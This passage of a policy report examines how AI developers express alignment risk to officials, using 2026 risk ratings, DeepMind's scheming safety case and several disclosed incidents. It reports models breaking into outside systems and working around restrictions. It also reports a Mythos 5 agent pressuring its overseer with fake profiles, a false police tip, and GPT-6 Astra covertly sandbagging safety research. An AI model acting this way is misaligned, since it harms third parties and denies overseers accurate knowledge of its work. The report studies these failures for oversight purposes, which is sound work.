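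Anthropic's earlier warnings may also have contributed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who blamed the affair on Amodei's "fear mongering". Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay presenting Mythos as emblematic of the threat from advanced AI. LeCun's criticism is too harsh if the warnings were accurate, and the NSA evidently took Mythos seriously after trying it. But a company that has persuaded officials that a model is dangerous should expect difficulty reassuring them about it two months later.

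Anthropic and the officials also disagreed about the risk itself. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what Amazon had obtained with it, while officials worried about what someone else might obtain from the same model. More testing could settle that question, and the specialists' talks in Washington made progress after the telephone calls had failed. Their success doesn't prove that the technical dispute was the main cause, because a new classifier also gave both sides a respectable way to end the ban.

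Albergotti writes, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the report is right, the officials to whom Amodei spent 12 June explaining how little the jailbreak unblocked were also worried about who was already using the model, and Anthropic may never have had the chance to address that concern.

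## Written claims about hidden misbehaviour, and later disclosures

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the government were arguing about jailbreaks, the system card for Fable 5 contained two different ratings of alignment risk. This is the risk that a model causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions, perhaps without revealing it. Anthropic rated the risk "low" in the card's summary and "very low" in the main text, and on 25 June it corrected the summary to "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low". Somebody who had read only the original summary and the August rating would not have known that the first "low" was a mistake or that Anthropic had since changed its assessment.

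### What the ratings leave open

Anthropic has rated this risk in writing since October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for later obligations under its own safety policy. It published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview in April. The fullest account is its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which also covers Model 2, a model for internal use.

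| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "very low", after the correction |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "low" |
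| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

The harm is the best-defined part of these ratings. Bowman and colleagues focused on actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. By August, Anthropic had listed eight ways this could happen. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full report, they include a model doing deliberately weak safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help later models, and copying itself to outside computers (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

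None of the ratings includes a number. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it promised Risk Reports that "quantify risk", but Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". In the April rating, the risk from Mythos Preview was higher than before but still "very low", so it could have grown by 10% or become ten times as large.

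The phrases don't specify a time period either. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month adds up to about 1.2% a year, and someone might call the first figure "very low" but not the second. Anthropic does say which models it means, and the August report covers events up to 15 July.

The August rating combines how likely harm is with how confident Anthropic is in that estimate. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. A minister who sees only that the rating has gone up can't tell whether the danger has grown, which might call for limits on the model, or the evidence has weakened, which might call for better tests. Directive 203 requires intelligence analysts to keep likelihood and confidence apart to avoid this confusion.

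Anthropic did explain the change in the system card for Fable 5.1, where it attributed its greater uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes another reason for lower confidence from an assessment of Model 2: the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". An official can use that sentence because it identifies what has gone wrong with the evidence and what the developer would have to replace.

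The difference between "low" and "very low" is also easily lost in reporting. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 as "low, but not negligible", leaving out the word "very". The omission hardly matters in ordinary English, but six months later Anthropic used that word to mark a formal change in its assessment.

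### How Anthropic reached "low"

The August report divides misalignment, meaning conduct that conflicts with what the developer intended, into three types. Anthropic already knows about some of it. Some might be unknown but pervasive, so that it would show up across a wide range of situations. The rest might be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each type, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

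risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that countermeasures fail to prevent

It then adds up the results. Anthropic describes the inputs in words:

| Type | Chance or expected harm | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm "low" | Harm "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, pervasive, severe | "Very unlikely" | Harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, context-dependent, severe | Expected harm "low" | Harm "likely to be mitigated" |

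Risk estimates expressed in words are hard to multiply. Suppose one reader of the middle row takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that countermeasures prevent 70% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.3% of a full catastrophe (1% × 30%). Another reader might take the phrases to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5% (10% × 45%). The second estimate is fifteen times the first, though the wording allows both readings.

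Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic supports this claim with tests in which models did poorly at hiding their reasoning and actions. If the claim is right, the fact that nobody has seen severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims fail if this one does.

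Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, the way it trained these particular models, and its assessment of their behaviour. The case is weaker than four independent reasons would make it, because at least the first and last depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. A model that was good at hiding misbehaviour would weaken both at once.

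Mowshowitz argues that the overall risk could never have been "very low" by Anthropic's own ratings. Anthropic rates the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He also thinks the eight pathways leave too much out, and is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although he considers a near-term catastrophe unlikely.

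The report has two limits that matter for what came later. Its analysis of misalignment covers harm that a model causes on purpose and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Hacking is not one of its core threats. An official who hears "low alignment risk" would need to know both limits to understand what Anthropic was rating.

Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. There might also be narrower kinds of misalignment that are harder to find and do more harm than it expects. These admissions are useful, but Anthropic doesn't quantify them in its list, and the word "low" conveys none of them.

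### A clean result with two explanations

Reliability and resistance to jailbreaks are easier to explain than the absence of hidden misbehaviour. A hospital can learn more about its letter-sorting model by trying it on more letters, and a developer that doubts its safeguards can hire better attackers. But if a model detects tests and behaves well in them, more tests of the same kind don't help, because a clean result could mean either that the model is well behaved or that it detected the test. The earlier audit calculation showed how much the second possibility weakens the result.

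The most recent figures come from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic published in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the company got them. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the investigator could connect this to a concrete choice the model made.

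Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. Opus 5 came out in July, so the share rose by about a third in less than four months.

The 43% doesn't mean that the model would have behaved badly in those cases if it had thought they were real, though a minister could easily read it that way. The choice might have been harmless, or the same one it would have made anyway. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can say how much to discount the audit.

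If an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no misbehaviour, the rule of three gives a rough upper bound of 1 in 333 on the rate. If recognising that it was being tested shaped the model's choices in 430 of those transcripts, and the auditor sets them aside, the remaining 570 give a weaker bound of 1 in 190. Even that bound may be too low, because a model probably finds it easiest to spot a test when the scenario is dramatic, and in that case the auditor has set aside the transcripts that matter most.

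An experiment in the August report, described by Mowshowitz, shows that test results can change when a model recognises the test. Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to get high scores by any means, including cheating. The model often cheated on a set of impossible coding tasks, but did so significantly less when the researchers described the same tasks as a test for cheating. The description made no significant difference for the version without this training. Developers can therefore measure the effect by giving a model the same tasks with and without such a description. Because Anthropic trained the model to behave this way, the result doesn't show that its released models do the same.

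Officials may also struggle with the idea that a better-behaved model can be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. For example, if an old model secretly misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 tasks and a new one in 1 of 20,000, but the new one is given work in which a failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per task is five times as high.

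### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind made a different argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model wasn't capable of doing severe harm in secret whatever its aims. The company argued that a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's, could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to act on them. The company said Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

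Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tested this argument by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and noted their concerns separately, to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how such a model could do severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-arguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's tendency to confirm its own view. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

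The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it only as research. The company hadn't defined severe harm in it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company also hadn't specified what evidence would make the case out of date, although it was working to improve some of the abilities that the case relied on its models lacking.

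The reviewers also challenged Google DeepMind's argument that severe harm takes great stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing it. They cited two accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary checks without any attempt at stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a mistaken software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

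The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike loss was well above it. Google DeepMind could answer that both were accidents, and that a saboteur would have to avoid suspicion beforehand. The second point might be true of a long campaign, but it is less convincing for a single change that looks like routine work.

The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show stealth or situational awareness on the test tasks. The tests gave only weak support to the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacked those abilities in real use. One reason is that the company hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could undermine the evidence on both abilities at once, so the two halves of the argument give less protection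 than they seem to.

The reviewers recommend that a developer assess the risk from every objection it can't answer, communicate that risk, and get it accepted. Google DeepMind had openly listed objections to its own case and said the case would still hold in the near future. But it didn't say how large a risk those objections left or why that risk should be accepted.

They advise reviewers to ask a developer how confident it is in its main claim, or at least which parts of the argument it considers weakest, and to identify the weakest parts themselves before seeing the answer. They didn't rate their own confidence in Google DeepMind's claim because the argument still had too many gaps for a rating to mean much.

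They didn't offer a number either. Two members tried to score how strongly each piece of evidence supported the claims. The exercise made them think harder, but they found the results "not directly useful" because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. This is a fair reason for developers to avoid numbers for this kind of risk, but it doesn't excuse them from explaining what their words mean.

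The reviewers' third counter-argument matches the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers rely on tests of the finished product. The reviewers judge Google DeepMind's document by the standards for a release decision, which is harsh if the document was only research. They call it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications, and attribute its gaps more to the state of the field than to one company. They could find so many faults partly because Google DeepMind had explained its argument clearly enough to criticise.

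### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and has seen material that the public hasn't. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

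When METR made its statement, neither it nor Anthropic knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system during a test in January. Anthropic found out in August. METR's statement is still accurate because it was about public use. But the case shows that "no major incidents" can mean little if nobody is likely to notice an incident.

A review can also lead the developer to change the report. METR wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and recommended the first review to readers because it covered the report as METR originally received it. An adviser who tells a minister that outsiders have endorsed a report therefore needs to check which version they read.

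In May, METR said that Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was also "very low". This doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. But one claim of "very low" risk had now been endorsed with reservations and another rejected as inadequately supported, so an official couldn't assume that the phrase always had the same amount of evidence behind it.

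Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of control during testing. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, and the next day it published the system card for Claude Opus 5, which repeated that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk". On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

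Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) gives the details and adds the incident from January. All four incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

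Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only when gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

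These figures show why ordinary tests hadn't given any warning. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of containing one. The rate comes from a badly configured hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

The UK's AISI reported a separate case on 4 August. In an oversight letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office described how AI agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. In September, Anthropic still planned to assess the test transcripts.

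Anthropic's reply did not reassure Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. In a follow-up letter, his office noted that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. By the same reckoning, the January incident went undetected for about seven months. Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since the company started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

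The letter also quotes Anthropic's description of a case in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain piece of software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". The model mistook the real world for a test and did something it might otherwise have refused to do. Researchers mostly worry about a different problem, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than usual. A developer that reports how often its models recognise tests should therefore also report how often they mistake real situations for tests.

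Anthropic took these events as a reason to move the rating up one step, while Casar took them as evidence that the company couldn't see what its models were doing. His reading is harsh, because Anthropic may have watched these exercises less closely than its staff's everyday use of the models. But it applies to the weak point of the August argument, which is its heavy reliance on the company noticing misbehaviour.

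### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and the company's own use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

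One of these cases involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. In July it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police objected mainly to the two months Anthropic took to detect the false tip and report it to them, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

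"Minimal impact" and "unacceptable" are compatible descriptions. Anthropic was describing the damage that had occurred, while the police had to consider what would have happened if the tip had looked credible. For two months, they would have had no reason to doubt it. People affected by such an incident need to know quickly, even when it turns out to be harmless, because they are often the only ones who can check.

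Axios reported on 9 October that the White House also wanted faster reports and was demanding immediate disclosure of incidents. For hidden misbehaviour, it is unclear whether "immediate" means as soon as the model acts, an automated search flags a transcript, or a person confirms what happened. If the reporting period starts when the model acts, a company can break the rule before it knows there is anything to report. Anthropic announced the first three break-ins a week after it started looking for them. Most of the delay came before that week, when nobody knew about the break-ins, and a duty to report known incidents immediately would not have shortened that part.

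The demand also raises the question of what counts as an incident. A break-in clearly does, but a false tip that goes straight to a spam folder is harder to classify. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a very broad definition would overwhelm officials, as the Frontier Model Forum warned. But if companies could wait until they were sure, reports due "immediately" might take weeks. California's law sets fixed deadlines, but only for much more serious events than these.

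### Weak work on safety research

On 4 November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the closest of these disclosures to what people usually mean by hidden misbehaviour. Its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

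A supervisor reading the model's work would have had little chance of noticing, because the tasks were so hard that the model failed most items under either description and no single failure looked suspicious. By a standard calculation, a tester would need about 490 items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, even if every item were independent. The comparison worked because OpenAI changed only the description, which let it measure what the model could do when it tried.

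The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. Staff would also have known that they needed another way to get the work done. Instead, they received poor work that looked like an honest attempt. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, but didn't find the exact cause.

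Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe related behaviour in simulations, where AI agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Officials can reasonably ask whether a staged scenario tells them anything about real use. OpenAI's finding is harder to dismiss because its staff first saw the problem in the model's work.

### Whether the earlier wording had prepared officials

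None of this contradicted the literal wording of Anthropic's ratings, because they concerned catastrophes and none occurred. The break-ins happened in a misconfigured exercise where the models had instructions to hack, which is quite different from a model deliberately working towards disaster. Anthropic had also listed "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research first among eight pathways, less than three months before OpenAI reported something very similar. Anyone who had studied that list would have recognised the November finding.

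The rating of "very low alignment risk" covered only the worst outcomes and gave no estimate of how often less serious things would go wrong. Few senior officials will have studied it, so a minister who heard the phrase on 24 July would most naturally have concluded that the company's models do what they are supposed to do. Six days later the minister would have learned that the models had broken into three organisations. Casar's letters suggest how such an official reacts. He wanted to know why the company hadn't noticed the break-ins, and he trusted its explanations less.

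The wording was also least informative about detection, which was the common problem in these cases. Anthropic missed break-ins for months, it took two months to report the false tip, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the weak research. Anthropic had admitted in August that its models might be better at hiding things than it believed. But in most of these cases the models don't appear to have hidden anything from the company. The evidence was in transcripts that nobody had read.

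## What a calibrated briefing would contain

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model gets its ten minutes with the minister and brings a one-page briefing. The example below is original to this report and draws on the experiments with officials, the intelligence rules and the disputes of 2026. The model, Larch, and all the figures are imaginary, and nobody has tested the format on real officials.

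### One page for the minister

The right-hand column is the briefing. The middle column shows the kind of sentence it replaces.

| Part | Poor sentence | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "Larch is our most capable model yet." | "Should we release Larch to everyone on Monday, give hospitals and banks an eight-week head start, or hold it back from everyone for eight weeks? We recommend the head start." |
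| Reliability | "Larch is highly reliable." | "Larch repairs flaws in hospital software. We expect about 4 of the first 20,000 repairs to stop a program from working. There is almost no chance (under 5%) of more than 20. Our confidence is moderate. Larch made 3,000 trial repairs without a failure, and our previous model failed 4 times in 20,000." |
| Jailbreaks | "Larch is well protected, though no protection is perfect." | "Within three months, somebody will almost certainly (over 95%) get a few forbidden answers out of Larch. It is very unlikely (about 10%, range 5–20%) that anyone will find a method that unblocks most hacking tasks. Our confidence is moderate. Forty testers attacked the release version for two months and found three minor methods but no broad one. Of 20 past events that we gave a 10% chance, 3 happened." |
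| Hidden misbehaviour | "The risk of hidden misbehaviour is very low." | "It is possible that Larch sometimes leaves a flaw in place on purpose. We have no sound basis for a probability. Our audit found nothing, but it caught only 6 of 10 models that we had trained to do this, and Larch may have recognised some of the tests. Hospitals should check its work with a different tool." |
| Harm if we are wrong | "The consequences could be serious." | "A failed repair could shut down a ward's records for hours. A major attack using Larch could close hospitals and banks for days and cost about $10 billion. If we release Larch to everyone now, we put the chance of such an attack within three months at about 1% (range 0.25–4%)." |
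| Models already in use | "Other models have similar abilities." | "Three public models can already find about half of the flaws that Larch finds. We expect a rival to match Larch in about six months." |
| What we did not test | "We tested Larch extensively." | "We did not test software more than ten years old, which one hospital in ten still uses, or attackers who keep trying for more than two months." |
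| Who disagrees | "Experts broadly support our assessment." | "The government's testers put the chance of a broad jailbreak at 25%, because they expect attackers to have better automated tools by summer." |
| What would change our advice | "We will continue to monitor the situation." | "We would hold Larch back from everyone if an outsider got it to carry out a whole attack before release. If a rival released an equally capable model first, the head start would lose most of its value." |
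| Options | "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks." | "Release now: 1% chance of a major attack, no cost of delay. Head start: 0.4%, $15 million. Delay for everyone: 0.7%, $50 million." |

The 1% is the product of two estimates: a 10% chance that someone finds a broad jailbreak, and a 10% chance that someone then uses it for a major attack before the company blocks it. Each could plausibly be from 5 to 20%, which gives the range of 0.25 to 4%. The first estimate is based on some testing and a record of past forecasts, but the second is only expert judgement, and the company should tell the minister so.

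The minister can compare the options despite this uncertainty. Assume that a head start prevents 60% of the attack risk, because hospitals and banks repair their software first, and that a delay for everyone prevents 30%. The table shows the expected damage plus the cost of waiting for each option.

| Chance of a major attack if everyone gets Larch now | Release now | Head start | Delay for everyone |
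|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (low end) | $25 million | $25 million | $68 million |
| 1% (company's estimate) | $100 million | $55 million | $120 million |
| 2.5% (using the government testers' 25%) | $250 million | $115 million | $225 million |
| 4% (high end) | $400 million | $175 million | $330 million |

The head start is cheapest or tied for cheapest in every row, so the minister doesn't have to decide whether the company or the government's testers are right. The 60% is also a judgement, but at the company's estimate the head start would pay for itself even if it prevented only 15% of the risk. Including deaths in hospitals, which the table leaves out, would strengthen the case for the head start.

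### When there is no defensible number

The company gives no probability for hidden misbehaviour. It uses "possible" as Sherman Kent did, for an important event whose chances nobody can estimate. It reports how many planted cases the audit caught, because an adviser can use that to update their own estimate. By the earlier calculation, someone who thought hidden misbehaviour was 5% likely before the audit should now put it at about 2%, and someone who started at 20% should now be at about 9%. The company has no special authority to say which starting point is right.

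If the minister insists on a figure, the company can say, "Our own experts' guesses run from 0.1% to 10%, and we can't tell you who is right." This is more honest than giving an average, and it leads to the more useful question of how to limit the harm if the highest guess is correct. For example, checking Larch's repairs with a different tool helps whether the true figure is 0.1% or 10%.

### Testing whether the official has understood

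A minister may nod along to a good briefing and remember little of it. Two of the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case have since co-written a paper proposing a way to check whether a decision-maker understands enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks the decision-maker to claim this understanding in a written statement and back it up by passing tests.

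The statement covers four subjects: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each subject, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. These are some of the paper's questions and tasks, in shortened form:

| Ability | Question or task |
|---|---|
| Reason | Which claims does your decision depend on, and which could you drop? |
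| Explain | Tell a non-specialist, in one paragraph, why you chose this and which parts you don't fully follow. |
| Predict | What happens to the argument if the safeguards work less well than claimed? What would a delay cost? |
| Challenge | Six months from now, the decision has turned out to be unsafe. What did you misjudge? Can you find the error that an expert has planted in the safety case? |
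| Revise | What evidence would reverse your recommendation? What would you do if the technical team you trusted had not understood a risk either? |

Some of the tests have clear pass marks. An explanation passes if the listener can then repeat the argument without more help. The decision-maker has to write down a prediction before the expert reveals the answer.

The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. A minister can safely ignore how a classifier works internally if the decision depends only on its miss rate. If the decision does depend on an item, the minister has to learn more, give a good reason for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

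Four people tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They wrote the tests but have not yet used them on anyone, so nobody knows whether passing leads to better decisions. But writing the statements did expose gaps. One entry recorded no understanding of how the team's own safety case reached a probability of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on that figure.

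The exercise also changed what the team was deciding. The team couldn't justify using the agent as first planned, so it considered whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. A minister who starts by choosing between release and no release might discover the option of a head start in the same way.

A minister won't take the whole test, since one exercise alone lasts 90 minutes. An adviser could take it, and the minister could answer three questions at the end of the briefing: What will you tell the hospitals? Would you decide differently if the government's testers are right? What would make you change your mind? The company should present this as a check on its own explanation, because few ministers will like being tested by a supplier.

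### What the specialists need

The minister's page is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, so specialists in government need a longer document. Kolt and colleagues say developers should use it to report risk assessments from before and after release, including the results of red-teaming and bounty programmes. It should also cover dangerous abilities, safeguards, incidents and near misses, and occasions when the developers' own procedures failed or staff didn't follow them.

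Under the proposal, only governments would receive details of training runs. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that report their own. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies might be the best recipients in their fields, so the part about Larch's hacking ability would go to a cybersecurity agency.

Existing standards cover parts of such a document. The NIST draft deals with statistical uncertainty, and the EU code deals with the conditions under which a justification lapses. For Larch, the document should also give the exact numbers of failures and trials, the version each group tested, the definition of a broad jailbreak, and the results on planted cases. A specialist could then recalculate every figure on the minister's page.

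A department that buys the model also has to check whether the developer's idea of serious harm matches its own. The fictional robot company couldn't simply rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, because the reviewers had assumed a threshold of $1 billion for that case and the company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A hospital could likewise suffer a disaster that the developer would count as minor.

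### Agreeing terms before the launch

In June 2026, Anthropic and the government argued about how serious a jailbreak was while deciding what to do about it. They could have settled much of this before the launch. About a month before Larch's release, the company, the minister's office and the government's testers could agree on definitions and responses. The following table is also invented.

| What somebody gets Larch to do | Other public models can do it too | No other public model can do it |
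|---|---|---|
| Answer single hacking questions | Repair within a week and notify the testers in writing | Repair within two days and call the minister's office the same day |
| Carry out several steps of an attack | Repair within two days and call the same day | Limit Larch to vetted users until the testers have checked the repair |
| Carry out a whole attack | Call within an hour and warn likely targets | Take Larch offline within an hour |

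Anthropic's severity scale could supply finer levels, but the two sides would still have to agree on a response to each. They should also agree on what ends a restriction, such as testers failing to repeat the attack in three days of trying. Otherwise a company can finish its repairs without knowing whether they are enough.

The company should ask the minister's office how likely a major attack would have to be before the office would delay a release. The answer may be vague at first, but the question is easier to discuss calmly when no release is pending. Both sides can then practise responding to an invented jailbreak reported on a Friday afternoon, to check whether they have the right phone numbers and read the table the same way.

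They should put the agreement in writing and review it whenever a minister or senior adviser leaves. The Pentagon's trial of percentages faded after the people who had pushed for it moved on. The company should also keep a record of its forecasts from the first day, because without one it can't honestly include the line about 3 events out of 20.

### Ten minutes by telephone

After the launch, the first news of a flaw may reach a minister by telephone, as it reached the Treasury secretary in June. The company won't have complete results by then, so it should separate what has happened from what might be possible. A good opening might be:

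> "This morning a researcher got past Larch's safeguards. Larch pointed out flaws in one type of program but did not write a working attack. Three older public models can do the same. We don't yet know whether the method works on harder targets, but we expect to know by six o'clock. We have blocked the accounts involved, and we can limit Larch to vetted users within an hour if you want that now. Your testers have the researcher's report and can try the method themselves. I will call you at six, whatever we find."

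This takes less than a minute and leaves time for questions. It avoids the ambiguous word "narrow" and includes the possibility that the method does more than the researcher has shown, which was the officials' main worry in June.

The minister will probably ask for odds. The company might reply, "There's about a one in five chance that it works on harder targets. Our confidence is low because we have only five earlier cases." If it has no earlier cases, the company should say that any number it gave before six o'clock would be a guess, and explain which response is easiest to reverse. Limiting Larch to vetted users for an afternoon would cause little disruption if the flaw turned out to be harmless.

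Before hanging up, the caller should ask what the minister has decided and repeat it back. The company should send the same account in writing to the minister's office and the testers within the hour. People who weren't on the call will soon have to act on it and should not have to rely on someone's memory of what the company said.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement is about a discovery rather than a product, but like the briefing on Larch, it had to describe a danger that readers couldn't examine for themselves.

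| Part of the briefing | The statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers |
| Likelihood | No probability; "they aren't an immediate threat to the public" |
| Confidence and reason | No confidence level; two companies found weaknesses separately |
| Harm if wrong | Not described |
| Comparison | The US post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected |
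| What is missing | The companies are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines; they name no algorithm |
| Who disagrees | Nothing |
| What would change the judgement | Nothing |
| Options and costs | One option, without a cost; the companies will move their own systems by the first half of 2027 |

The line about the companies' own systems is the most informative. The companies had planned to finish the move several years later, so they evidently take the problem seriously enough to spend money on it. The statement also identifies the unaffected systems and acknowledges some of what it withholds.

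The word "immediate" is the least clear part. It could mean this week or this year, and a hospital that needs a year to replace its encryption has to know which. The phrase "to the public" leaves open whether governments or banks are in more danger.

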